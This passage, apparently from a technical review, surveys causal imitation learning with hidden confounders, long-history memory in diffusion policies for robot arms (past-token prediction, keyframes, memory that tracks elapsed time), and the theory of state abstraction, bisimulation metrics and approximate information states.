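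Both methods beat cloning on a lunar-landing game and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. With enough data, they nearly matched the demonstrator on the robots. The team added noise of exactly the form the methods assume, so these tests show that the correction works when its assumptions hold. The guarantee's bound still grows with the square of the task's length, and it loosens as the instrument gets weaker.

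Comparing a cloned policy with one trained through an instrument can also reveal the noise. If both have learned their targets correctly, the difference between their actions in a state is the average noise there.

### How long the noise lasts

The learner should use history to infer hidden context and act on it, but not to reproduce noise. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, last revised in January 2026, handles both together. In its example, airline staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the data omit, but not about fluctuations in operating costs, which also change the final price.

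Cloning with history fails here because the history contains information about the noise as well as the season. The policy learns to predict both, and in a rollout it adds its predicted noise to the real noise.

The paper assumes that noise is independent of the noise k steps earlier. It can then use the history up to k steps ago as an instrument, and it looks for a policy that satisfies

E[action at t − policy(history up to t) | history up to t−k] = 0.

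The policy's errors must average to zero among all recordings that share the same older history. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps, because the recorded steps share noise with the recorded action.

The tests used the ticket example and three simulated robots, whose demonstrators knew the changing target speed. Cloning performed about equally badly with and without history. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the context. DML-IL scored higher than both cloning and ResiduIL.

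The main weakness is the value of k. In one test, the noise lasted 10 steps, but the team gave the algorithm a smaller number. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the demonstrator without noise.

| Assumed k | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

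Overestimating k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the ticket task, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL, because history from 20 steps earlier contains little information about the current season.

An engineer generally cannot determine k from the data and has to choose it from knowledge of the task. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for finding a valid instrument within its model. Such a test can narrow the choice, but its result still depends on the model's assumptions.

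The method also requires that the noise be added to the action. If the noise affects the action in a more complicated way, as it often does in medical data, even unlimited recordings give only upper and lower limits on what the demonstrator intended, unless further assumptions are made. If the noise never becomes independent of its own past, the learner cannot separate it from the demonstrator's intentions at all.

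### A compass that responds to the wind

Another approach is to choose inputs with which ordinary cloning can match the demonstrator despite hidden variables. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a graphical condition for choosing them. Roughly, the chosen inputs must block every route by which a hidden variable could link the demonstrator's action to the outcome, other than through the action's own effects.

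Checking this condition over a thousand steps is impractical. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, assume that all influences on the present, including hidden ones, reach back at most k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They can then solve the problem for a short window and reuse the answer throughout the episode.

Tagor and colleagues mainly test their method on a four-legged robot in a maze with an unseen wind. The demonstrator sees which way the robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, and the wind disturbs its reading. The compass predicts the demonstrator's turns in the recordings, but the relationship changes when the wind does. In a second maze, a humanoid robot has a vibration sensor that responds to earth tremors. The method removes the compass from the inputs in the first maze and the vibration sensor in the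 second.

| Maze | Demonstrator | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without the sensor | Best method without the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The figures are success rates after the wind or tremors have changed. The differences in the large humanoid maze are within the margin of error. The policies without the sensor also received a window of recent steps, which the others apparently did not, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the sensor's effect. The best methods in the last column also learn from their own attempts in the maze, which helps them recover after drifting off course.

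Before the wind or tremors changed, the policies trained with reinforcement learning or GAIL earned similar rewards with and without the sensor, and some did better with it. Closed-loop tests exposed copycat driving policies because each policy's actions changed its own inputs. Such tests expose a proxy that depends on an outside condition only if they also change that condition.

The method needs a correct causal diagram, which Tagor and colleagues had because they built the mazes. Even there, hiding the robot's orientation broke the full condition for exact imitation, and they relied on the remaining inputs being informative enough. In the large four-legged maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best, and most methods did markedly worse with no past steps or with 100.

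## Robot arms that must remember what they have done

Simulated walkers needed a second frame mainly to work out their speed, but some robot-arm tasks require a much longer memory. Suppose an arm has to scoop two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that already holds a few, and then press a button. The scene looks much the same after one handful as after two, so the arm has to remember how many it has delivered.

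Engineers usually train such arms by behavioural cloning. Many leading policies take in only the current frame or a few recent ones, because longer histories have often made policies worse. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 explain this failure differently, and some of their results conflict.

All three study diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes the noise from them in several steps, guided by the camera images, until they form a plausible sequence of actions, called an action chunk. It can therefore imitate a demonstrator who sometimes reaches left and sometimes right, whereas a policy trained by regression gives a single best guess, which may fall between the two. The robot usually carries out several actions from a chunk before it plans again.

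### Predicting the past as well as the future

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the test that Wen and colleagues had used on walkers, in which a small network predicts a policy's actions from the policy's earlier ones. They divided the network's error on the demonstrator's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable from earlier ones than the demonstrator's are.

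On three simulated tasks, policies trained by regression had ratios above 1, as copycat policies would, but the diffusion policies had ratios far below 1. Torne and colleagues conclude that modern policies often make too little use of their past actions, rather than too much.

A low ratio is weak evidence that a policy underuses its memory, because a policy that fumbles is also hard to predict. With raw history, the diffusion policies completed 17% of runs on one of the three benchmark tasks and none on the other two. A more direct test is to change the history and keep the current observation the same. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) ran this test on a two-armed robot with a memory module. Swapping the history changed the joint commands by 0.0076 radians, while changing only the random seed changed them by 0.0674. The robot chose the target that its history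 called for in 6 of 32 runs on one task and 8 of 32 on another, so at least some policies do underuse their memory.

Torne and colleagues' remedy, past-token prediction, adds a second job to training. The policy receives the frames from k steps ago up to now, and has to output the actions it took over that period as well as the next h actions:

predicted actions from t−k to t+h = policy(observations from t−k to t).

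To do this well, the policy has to extract from the images what the robot did. The adversary that Wen and colleagues used on walkers did the opposite by removing information about the previous action.

They train the policy in stages to save time. They first train the image encoder, which turns each frame into a list of numbers, on short histories. They then freeze the encoder, store its output for every frame, and train the rest of the policy on long histories. This matched ordinary training in a fifth of the time.

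The extra predictions also help when the robot is running. The policy draws several candidate sequences, each including a reconstruction of the actions already taken. The robot compares each reconstruction with the actions it actually took, picks the candidate with the smallest squared error, and carries out that candidate's next actions. Drawing five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

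The table gives success rates in simulation. The four standard tasks can mostly be done without a long memory. In the block task, an arm moves a block to the centre and then has to put it back exactly where it was. The long peg task also depends on something the robot saw earlier.

| Policy | Four standard tasks, average | Block task | Long peg task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no history | 64% | 28% | 12% |
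| Diffusion, raw history | 19% | 20% | 3% |
| Diffusion, past-token prediction | 73% | 98% | 93% |
| Regression, no history | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Regression, raw history | 50% | 100% | 89% |
| Regression, past-token prediction | 55% | 99% | 90% |

The diffusion policies needed past-token prediction to succeed. The regression policies hardly needed it, because they solved both memory tasks with raw history alone. Something about how the diffusion policies learned therefore kept them from using the history in these tasks, rather than the history itself being the obstacle.

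*T4CT* (2026) offers a possible reason in its analysis of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the network's input includes a mixture of noise and the demonstrator's action, and this mixture weakens the signal that would teach the network to use its memory. Presumably the mixture contains some information about which option the demonstrator chose. In a rollout, the robot starts from pure noise, which contains no such information. A regression policy never receives this information in training, which would fit the results in the table.

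Torne and colleagues also tested four tasks on real robots, such as moving exactly two scoops to a target. Policies trained with past-token prediction succeeded in 70% of runs on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with raw history almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. They often missed grasps or put objects down inaccurately, whereas the policies without history tended to replace the wrong object or miscount the scoops.

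### Longer action chunks and what they teach

*BPP* attributes the harm from using history to the demonstrations themselves. Its simulated tasks cannot be solved from the current frame alone. In one, the robot has to press buttons in the order 1112134, on a grid where the buttons change places with each episode. After a 1, the next button may be another 1, a 2 or a 3, so remembering only the last press is not enough.

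Diffusion policies given raw history did worse on these tasks than an oracle policy given the true task state, such as the number of buttons pressed. But they did not collapse as such policies did in Torne and colleagues' experiments. The team suspected that long action chunks were helping, and compared policies trained to predict 10 actions at a time with policies trained to predict 50.

A probe, a small classifier, was trained to predict how many buttons had been pressed from a policy's internal features. On held-out demonstrations, it did well with both the short-chunk and long-chunk policies. In rollouts, its error grew 7.2-fold for the short-chunk policy and 2.9-fold for the long-chunk one. Short chunks also made the policy with raw history much less successful but had little effect on the oracle.

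Training on long chunks improves what the policy learns, apart from any benefit of planning less often. The team tested this by training a policy on chunks of 50 actions but having it replan after every 10. It still clearly beat the policy trained on chunks of 10.

A plausible explanation is that the next 10 actions often just continue the current movement. The next 50 are more likely to include the start of the move to another button, and to predict them the policy needs information about which button comes next.

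This works only if the policy can predict the later actions from its inputs. In the red-light example it cannot, because the inputs don't show when the light will change. With chunks of ten actions, the copycat makes 55 errors in 900 predictions over the recording, and a policy that reads the light perfectly still makes 45. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, about the same as the 1.0 points for single actions, so long chunks would not discourage copying there.

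The benefit may also depend on training data being scarce. *Short-to-Long Distillation* reports that, with enough data, a longer action history can replace the prediction of future chunks without loss of performance.

### The coverage argument

Even with long chunks, the probe was less accurate in rollouts than on demonstrations. *BPP* attributes this to poor coverage, meaning that the training data includes too few of the histories that occur in rollouts. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow range of them.

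Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes ten grasps. A demonstrator who succeeds at 95% of grasps completes all ten without a miss in 60% of recordings. A robot that succeeds at 70% does so in 3% of its runs. Most of the robot's histories therefore contain misses, and many contain combinations of misses that no demonstrator produced. A feature that indicates how many grasps have been completed in the recordings may be misleading in those runs.

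The team then tested an extra loss, similar to past-token prediction, in a setting that should have favored it. They trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is exactly what the policy needs to remember. Predictions on held-out demonstrations improved. In rollouts, accuracy at predicting the number fell from 86% to 18%, not much better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven possibilities. The policy's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The team concludes that the bottleneck is coverage rather than the network's design or training objective.

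"Success" is the share of the seven presses that match the password. Because four of the seven digits are 1, a policy that pressed only 1 would score 57%, slightly more than the policy with raw history. The score is therefore a poor measure of memory, and the probe is stronger evidence. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to recover the right information from demonstrations and lose it in rollouts, but not that every other design or loss would fail on the same data.

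*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) provides separate support for the coverage argument. In the paper's simulation, a robot has to lift a bar and hold it level but cannot see where the bar is heaviest. Extending the policy's history from 2 steps to 16 left success at 85.6% for bars like those in the demonstrations, but reduced it from 21.7% to 6.7% for bars with the weight in new places.

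### Choosing keyframes

More varied demonstrations would improve coverage, but they are expensive. *BPP* instead reduces the number of different histories that the policy can receive. Its method, Big Picture Policies, replaces the full record with a few keyframes:

1. For each task, an engineer writes a yes-or-no question about an event that matters, such as whether the gripper has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl.
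2. About once a second, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compares the current camera image with the previous one and answers the question.
3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system saves that frame as a keyframe.
4. The policy chooses its actions from the current frame and the saved keyframes.

A robot that misses twice before it gets a handful ends up with much the same keyframes as one that succeeds at once, so the policy receives a familiar input even though the demonstrations contained no such history. Wen and colleagues instead used keyframes to give certain training examples more weight, and did not change the policy's input.

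The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer. The team therefore withholds each keyframe for the first three seconds during training, so the policy learns to act before the answer arrives.

They tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot.

| Task | Current frame only | Raw history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
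| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap the mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Unstack and restack three pieces | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean of the four tasks | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The advertised 70% gain over past-token prediction is relative, and the absolute gain is 21.8 percentage points. The figures for the stacking task are the average share of the task completed, not success rates. Keyframes and past-token prediction each completed the whole task in only 2 of 18 runs.

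With raw history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, or tried to grasp again when it already held some. It seemed to replay the demonstrations and ignore the current image.

Past-token prediction helped where earlier movements reveal the state of the task, as with the mugs and the stacking pieces. In the drawer task, the arm pulls away the same way whether it has found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key. A policy can therefore reconstruct its past movements perfectly and still lack the information to decide whether to search that drawer again.

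Keyframes help partly because an engineer tells the system which events matter. In the mug task, simply saving the first frame of each episode raised success to 70%, because that frame shows which mug was in the machine. The method also depends on the model's answers being correct. When the model misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful one, the robot pressed the button too early.

### Raw history with enough data

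In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that how badly raw history fails depends on the amount of data, the network and the task. They trained nearly 200 policies, mostly on five simulated tasks, with three amounts of data for each task and histories of up to 80 steps.

Two of the tasks require memory. In both, a block starts on the left or right, and the robot has to move it to the centre, move away, and then return it to the side it came from. The robot pushes the block in one task and grasps it in the other.

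They used two measures to separate failures of memory from failures of handling. Manipulation completion is the share of runs in which the block reaches the centre and then either side. Contextual success is the share of those completed runs that end on the correct side. For example, if a robot completes 100 of 200 runs and chooses the correct side in 90 of those 100, manipulation completion is 50%, contextual success is 90%, and overall success is 45%.

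In the pushing task, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when given 24 demonstrations, but better when given 48 or 96. When the long-history policies failed, they usually hadn't pushed the block properly. Those that could complete the push usually also chose the correct side.

The grasping version needed less data, and policies with long histories already worked well with 12 demonstrations. Grasping tolerates larger errors than pushing does. The policies typically gripped the block a centimetre or more off centre and could still succeed, but in pushing, a small error in the point of contact makes the block turn.

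Agarwal and colleagues infer that long-history policies fail mainly because they have not learned to handle the block, and only rarely because they forget. But the two measures do not fully separate these causes. Contextual success is measured only on completed runs, and the policy may have remembered less well in the others. Forgetting can also cause poor handling. In the grasping task, policies with very short histories could not distinguish bringing the block to the centre from taking it back, so they switched between the two plans, moved jerkily and missed their grasps.

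The design of the network also mattered. One common design joins the features of all past frames into one long vector. Another, cross-attention, keeps the time steps separate and learns how much weight to give each. The two performed about equally well when histories were short, but cross-attention did better when histories were long and data were scarce. A transformer design like the one Torne and colleagues used mostly failed in the simulated tasks, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. That could explain why Torne and colleagues found raw history so harmful.

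In a task with a square part and 50 demonstrations, policies with the single-vector design still showed the usual symptom of a spurious proxy. As their histories grew longer, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but succeeded less often at the task.

Their success rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Each simulated result comes from one training run, and for most runs they tested several saved versions of the policy and reported the best. This should affect comparisons between policies less than it affects the absolute figures.

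### Training over varied context lengths

Agarwal and colleagues propose varying the length of the history during training when data are scarce. At each training step, they draw a length m and show the policy only the last m frames. Training on short histories should make the policy less likely to rely on accidental details of long ones, while training on long histories still teaches it to remember. ChauffeurNet's dropout uses a similar idea.

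They tried two schedules. One uses the full length in 80% of the draws and a random shorter length in the rest. The other starts with the shortest length, adds longer ones over the first half of training, and then switches to the first schedule.

With the smallest datasets, policies trained with this method succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best policy trained on raw history alone. Long-history policies then matched the best short-history ones. With more data, the method did not hurt performance. The gradual schedule worked better with little data and the other schedule worked better with plenty, so an engineer may still have to try both.

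### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

More data narrowed the gap in both papers. In *BPP*'s mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy that used raw history perform worse, perhaps because they contained more varied behaviour. With enough demonstrations, it matched the policy that used keyframes. The main test used 200 demonstrations, and the team had collected 900.

More data may not always be enough. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task in which an agent sees its goal once, at a random moment, and must reach it at the end. Policies with the full history succeeded less often as the task got longer, and their success rate seemed to level off as the team added demonstrations.

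The results conflict most clearly on the marshmallow task. In *BPP*, a policy given raw history succeeded in 25% of runs, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used fewer demonstrations and report a high success rate over 20 trials.

| | *BPP* | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 250 | 100 |
| History | Four past frames, three seconds apart | 92 steps in a row |
| Raw-history policy also predicts past actions | No | Yes |
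| Cameras | Four | Two |
| Final signal | Press a button | Close the gripper at a small platform |

The type of network is unlikely to explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues tried three designs on this task, including a transformer, and all three performed similarly.

The two teams also mean different things by raw history. The original code for diffusion policies predicted past actions, and Agarwal and colleagues kept that feature in their baseline, so their raw-history policy is more like *BPP*'s past-token prediction than *BPP*'s raw history. But past-token prediction succeeded in only 35% of *BPP*'s marshmallow runs, so this difference does not explain the whole gap.

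The spacing of the frames seems more likely to explain the different outcomes. With frames three seconds apart, the moment the marshmallows fall may not appear in any of them, whereas an unbroken record would include it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the different robots could explain the outcomes. Training policies on one robot with both kinds of history would test the effect of spacing.

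The papers also disagree about the effect of freezing the image encoder. Torne and colleagues froze it to save time and found no loss of performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing it helped past-token prediction succeed in most of their tasks, though not in the pushing task. In *BPP*'s password task, freezing the encoder reduced the score from 55.5% to 43.5%.

These results are compatible if freezing the encoder helps mainly in combination with past-token prediction. Torne and colleagues also froze the encoder in their raw-history policies, and those still failed, so freezing alone was not enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that predicting past actions without freezing did not consistently help either. *BPP* tested freezing without past-token prediction, the combination one would expect to do badly.

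The encoders had also been trained differently before the teams froze them. *BPP*'s encoder had been trained only on current frames. That training does little to make an encoder record whether the robot has just pressed a button, which is the information the password policy needs from older frames. Torne and colleagues' encoder had been trained on short histories and long action chunks, so it may have kept more of the relevant information. Freezing an encoder prevents it from learning any new features from long histories, whether they are shortcuts or useful information.

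Selecting among candidate actions at run time adds little in either set of results. Agarwal and colleagues' policies succeeded in 176 of 200 runs on one task and 190 of 200 on another with selection, compared with 175 and 188 without it.

### Learning what to retrieve

Dashora and colleagues' method uses the slow vision-language model before the robot starts, to mark the parts of the training images that matter for the task, now or later. A second network learns to compress the whole history into a short code from which a decoder can reconstruct those parts. The policy acts on this code, so the robot does not have to query the vision-language model during the task.

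This method averaged a 91.5% success rate across three simulated tasks and one real one, compared with 66.8% for keyframes. Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures in simulation. The policies with raw history or keyframes failed only in handling the bar when the robot had to lift an unevenly weighted one, but all their failures in counting cubes were memory errors. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation therefore fits some tasks much better than others.

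A policy trained on perfectly timed keyframes did worse than one trained with moderate random shifts in the timing, but large shifts also reduced performance. Exact timing makes the training inputs too uniform, and very loose timing brings back the coverage problem.

*Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HALO, a method that keeps the full record but lets the policy use only the few most relevant entries at each step. During training, the policy also answers questions about the past, such as where an object was. A language model writes these questions from descriptions of the recordings. HALO succeeded in 41% of simulated runs and 55% of real ones, compared with 22% and 36% for a standard transformer. When trained without the questions, it succeeded in 31% of the simulated runs.

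Both methods train memory with an extra loss on expert recordings, so *BPP*'s experiment with the true task state does not show that such losses generally hurt. The difference may lie in the target, since many incidental features can predict a single count in clean demonstrations, whereas reconstructing part of an image or answering varied questions requires details of particular events. HALO's questions also had to stay in training throughout. On a task that required finding an object, training on questions and actions together gave 64% success, while training on questions first and actions afterwards gave 44%, barely more than the 42% without questions.

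In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) object to deciding in advance what a robot should remember. Keyframes, for example, can leave out the movement between events, which may matter when a robot folds cloth. They first train the memory to reconstruct past images, actions and joint positions, and to estimate how far the task has progressed. They then train it together with the policy, and report an average improvement of at least 26% over the same policy without memory.

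Their measure of progress is the share of the demonstration's time that has passed. A memory trained on this target could learn to track time instead of what the robot has accomplished.

### Memory that counts time instead of events

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a policy that relied on time in this way. In their main simulated task, a robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target between one and five times, then press a button. The policy's memory holds 32 time-stamped frames spread evenly over the episode. Demonstrators work at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

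Forcing the robot to stand still for five seconds twice per episode reduced its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50 runs. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. All 16 successes came from episodes that required only one repetition.

To test whether the pauses had disturbed the robot in some other way, Zhang and An repeated them but kept the paused frames out of the memory and stopped the memory's clock. The robot then succeeded in 45 of 50 runs, so the failures came from what the memory had recorded.

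They also ran the task without pauses and changed only the time stamps. When the stamps ran 1.5 times too fast, success fell to 18 of 50, and every failure came from pressing too early. When the stamps ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. For this policy, elapsed time was a spurious proxy for progress.

Deleting the time stamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them succeeded in only 21 of 50 runs with pauses, because the paused frames still took up space in the memory and looked like additional work. Similarly, the controller of Lee's drone switched to the measured velocity when it no longer received the last command.

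Zhang and An added pauses to the demonstrations, which had contained almost none, but the failure remained, and the policy counted less accurately even in episodes without pauses. Changing how the memory stores the past worked better. They merged every stretch in which the scene returned to an earlier state, so that a pause took up no extra room. This recovered at least half of the lost success without any retraining. It also worked when the robot moved its wrist back and forth instead of standing still, a case that a filter that removes only identical frames would have missed.

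## State abstraction and bisimulation as accounts of what may be forgotten

When Zhang and An merged the frames of a pause, they treated two different histories as the same. Every agent with limited memory has to do this with some histories, because a full history keeps growing and never repeats. State abstraction is the theory of which differences an agent can safely ignore.

A state abstraction is a map that sorts states or histories into groups and treats each group as a single state. A policy that uses the abstraction has to act the same way for every member of a group. Keeping only keyframes, as *BPP* does, is a practical example.

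Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent observes the full state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The value of a state is the expected total discounted reward from following the best policy from there. The value of an action in that state is the expected total if the agent takes that action first and then follows the best policy.

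### What a grouping has to preserve

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier abstractions into five types, ordered from those that discard the least information to those that discard the most. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what each type guarantees. Planning here means solving the smaller problem whose states are groups of the original states. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience.

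| What all states in a group share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each group | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
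| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

As the bottom row shows, a planner can go wrong if it merges states that share only a best action. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, and the best action in either room is to press a button. Pressing it gives a reward of 10 in the first room and 2 in the second, and entering the first room gives a reward of −1. The agent should enter the first room, for a total of 9. If a planner merges the rooms and averages their rewards, it estimates that pressing the button gives 6 in both. It then values entering the first room at 5 and the second at 6, so it wrongly picks the second.

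The right policy, entering the first room and pressing the button, is still available after the rooms are merged. The planner fails to find it because the merge removes the reason to prefer that room. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search policies directly may still work with such groups of states.

Their example is a small grid world in which the state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values requires the coordinates and the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for one useless action. The coordinates are enough to preserve the best action and its value. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action without its value, but planning with only that coordinate gives a bad policy.

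Behavioural cloning has the weakest of these requirements. A cloned policy only needs groups of histories within which the demonstrator always acts the same way, and training checks this only on the recorded histories.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is the most cautious type of abstraction. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. The definition refers to the groups it is defining, but a simple procedure finds them. It starts with all states in one group, splits the group wherever rewards differ, and then keeps splitting any group whose states have different probabilities of reaching some other group, until no such differences remain.

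Under this definition, an agent can forget anything that affects neither the rewards nor what happens later, whatever the demonstrator's habits. In de Haan and colleagues' example, two traffic situations that differ only in whether the brake light is on count as the same state, because the light doesn't affect what happens on the road. Situations that differ in the car's speed must be kept separate, because speed affects where the car will be next.

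Exact bisimulation is too strict for measured quantities. Suppose one state leads to a jackpot with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. Bisimulation treats them as different even if the difference matters little.

### A distance between states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. Up to a choice of scale, it is

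d(s, s′) = max over actions of [difference in reward + γ × W(next states from s, next states from s′)].

W is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution over next states into another, where moving probability p from state u to state v takes p · d(u, v) work. Two actions that lead to different but similar states are therefore close.

Since d appears on both sides of the formula, we start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly. For γ = 0.9, after 44 rounds the error in each distance is at most 1% of the largest possible distance. The final distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

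In the jackpot example, suppose the jackpot gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the dead end gives no reward, and γ is 0.9. The distance between the jackpot and the dead end is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Turning one starting state's distribution into the other's moves 0.01 of the probability over that distance, so W is 0.1, and the two starting states are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 apart. Their values are 4.50 and 4.59, which also differ by 0.09.

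In general, the difference in value can never exceed the distance:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

Ferns and colleagues prove this by following value iteration, which computes values in rounds. Each round sets a state's value to the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

1. Before the first round, all values and distances are 0, so the inequality holds.
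2. Suppose it holds after some round. Moving probability p from state u to state v then changes the expected value by at most p × d(u, v).
3. The cheapest way of reshaping one distribution into the other therefore changes the expected value by at most W.
4. In the next round, the two states' values can differ by at most the difference in reward plus γW, for whichever action makes this largest. That is the new distance, so the inequality still holds.

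An engineer can therefore merge similar states and bound the resulting error in their values. If every state in a group lies within ε of one chosen member, the value computed for the group differs from the true value of each member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 on a scale of values from 0 to 10.

The bound works in only one direction, because two states can have equal values and still be far apart. The calculation also takes a lot of computing time and needs a complete model of the environment. Ferns and colleagues tried a simpler distance that ignores how similar the possible next states are. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests, but with a high γ it switched abruptly from merging almost nothing to merging everything.

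### From states to histories

An agent with partial observations can treat its entire history as the state. That state is always Markov but hardly useful, so the agent needs a summary. The classic summary is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. For the two-armed gambling machine described earlier, the belief state is one number, the probability that arm A is right. Computing it requires a model of the environment, including how often each arm pays.

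Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define the broader notion of an information state. A summary of history is an information state if two conditions hold for every history and every action:

- Expected reward given the history and action = expected reward given the summary and action.
- P(next summary | history, action) = P(next summary | summary, action).

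If both conditions hold, planning with the summary gives a policy as good as any that uses the whole history. The conditions extend bisimulation's requirements on rewards and transitions to histories. They do not depend on how likely anyone is to choose a given action, so the summary can leave out a feature that only helps predict what the demonstrator will do.

A belief state meets both conditions, but sometimes a much smaller summary does too. Suppose, for example, that a machine wears out at random and its owner can learn its condition only by stopping it for inspection. The condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. Elapsed time is a legitimate part of the summary because the machine gives no other evidence of its wear.

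A window of recent frames often does not meet the conditions. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes an agent that moves along a row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and returns it to the first cell. The agent sees only the cell's colour, which does not determine the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule based on colour earns about 4.0, while a sequence of actions chosen by time step earns 10, the maximum.

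An agent whose summary leaves something out can therefore easily come to rely on a clock. This clock works because an agent that never errs moves exactly one cell per step, so the time matches its position. After one wrong action, the agent returns to the first cell while the clock keeps running, and the time no longer matches its position.

An inadequate summary can also make random actions worthwhile. In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing, and the best fixed rule takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time. The cloned policy that waits at the drawer handle and moves with some probability at each step is in a similar position.

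### Approximate summaries

Learned summaries are never exact. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary an approximate information state if its reward predictions are off by at most ε and its predicted distribution over next summaries is off by at most δ. Over T steps, the resulting policy falls short of the best history-based policy by at most

2[Tε + (T − 1)ρδ].

If δ is the total absolute difference in probabilities, ρ is half the range of the estimated values. For a task of 20 steps whose values lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.002, the shortfall is at most 2 × (0.020 + 0.019) = 0.078. If every step has its own reward, the range of values grows with T, so the bound grows with T².

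These are limits on the largest error over all histories and actions. In practice, Subramanian and colleagues train a network to reduce a weighted average of the squared errors on the agent's experience. The average can be low even if the error is large on a history that rarely appears in that experience.

### Why a Markov summary can be useless

The second condition, the Markov property for summaries, is easily broken by careless merging. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, in which an abstraction merges two of them. From the merged state, one action leads to state A with probability 0.5, but that probability can be 1 if we also know what the agent did just before. Because the agent can stay in the merged state for any number of steps, predicting where it goes next may require memory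 of any length, although the original problem required none.

An abstraction that puts every history in one group is useless, but it satisfies the Markov property because the next group is always the same and the summary predicts it perfectly. Networks trained to predict their own next summary can collapse towards this solution. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) observed a partial collapse in simulated robots, where summaries of 50 numbers came to vary in far fewer independent ways. The usual precaution is to hold the target fixed while training adjusts the prediction, so that the network cannot make its task easier by simplifying the target. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents the collapse in a simple linear case.

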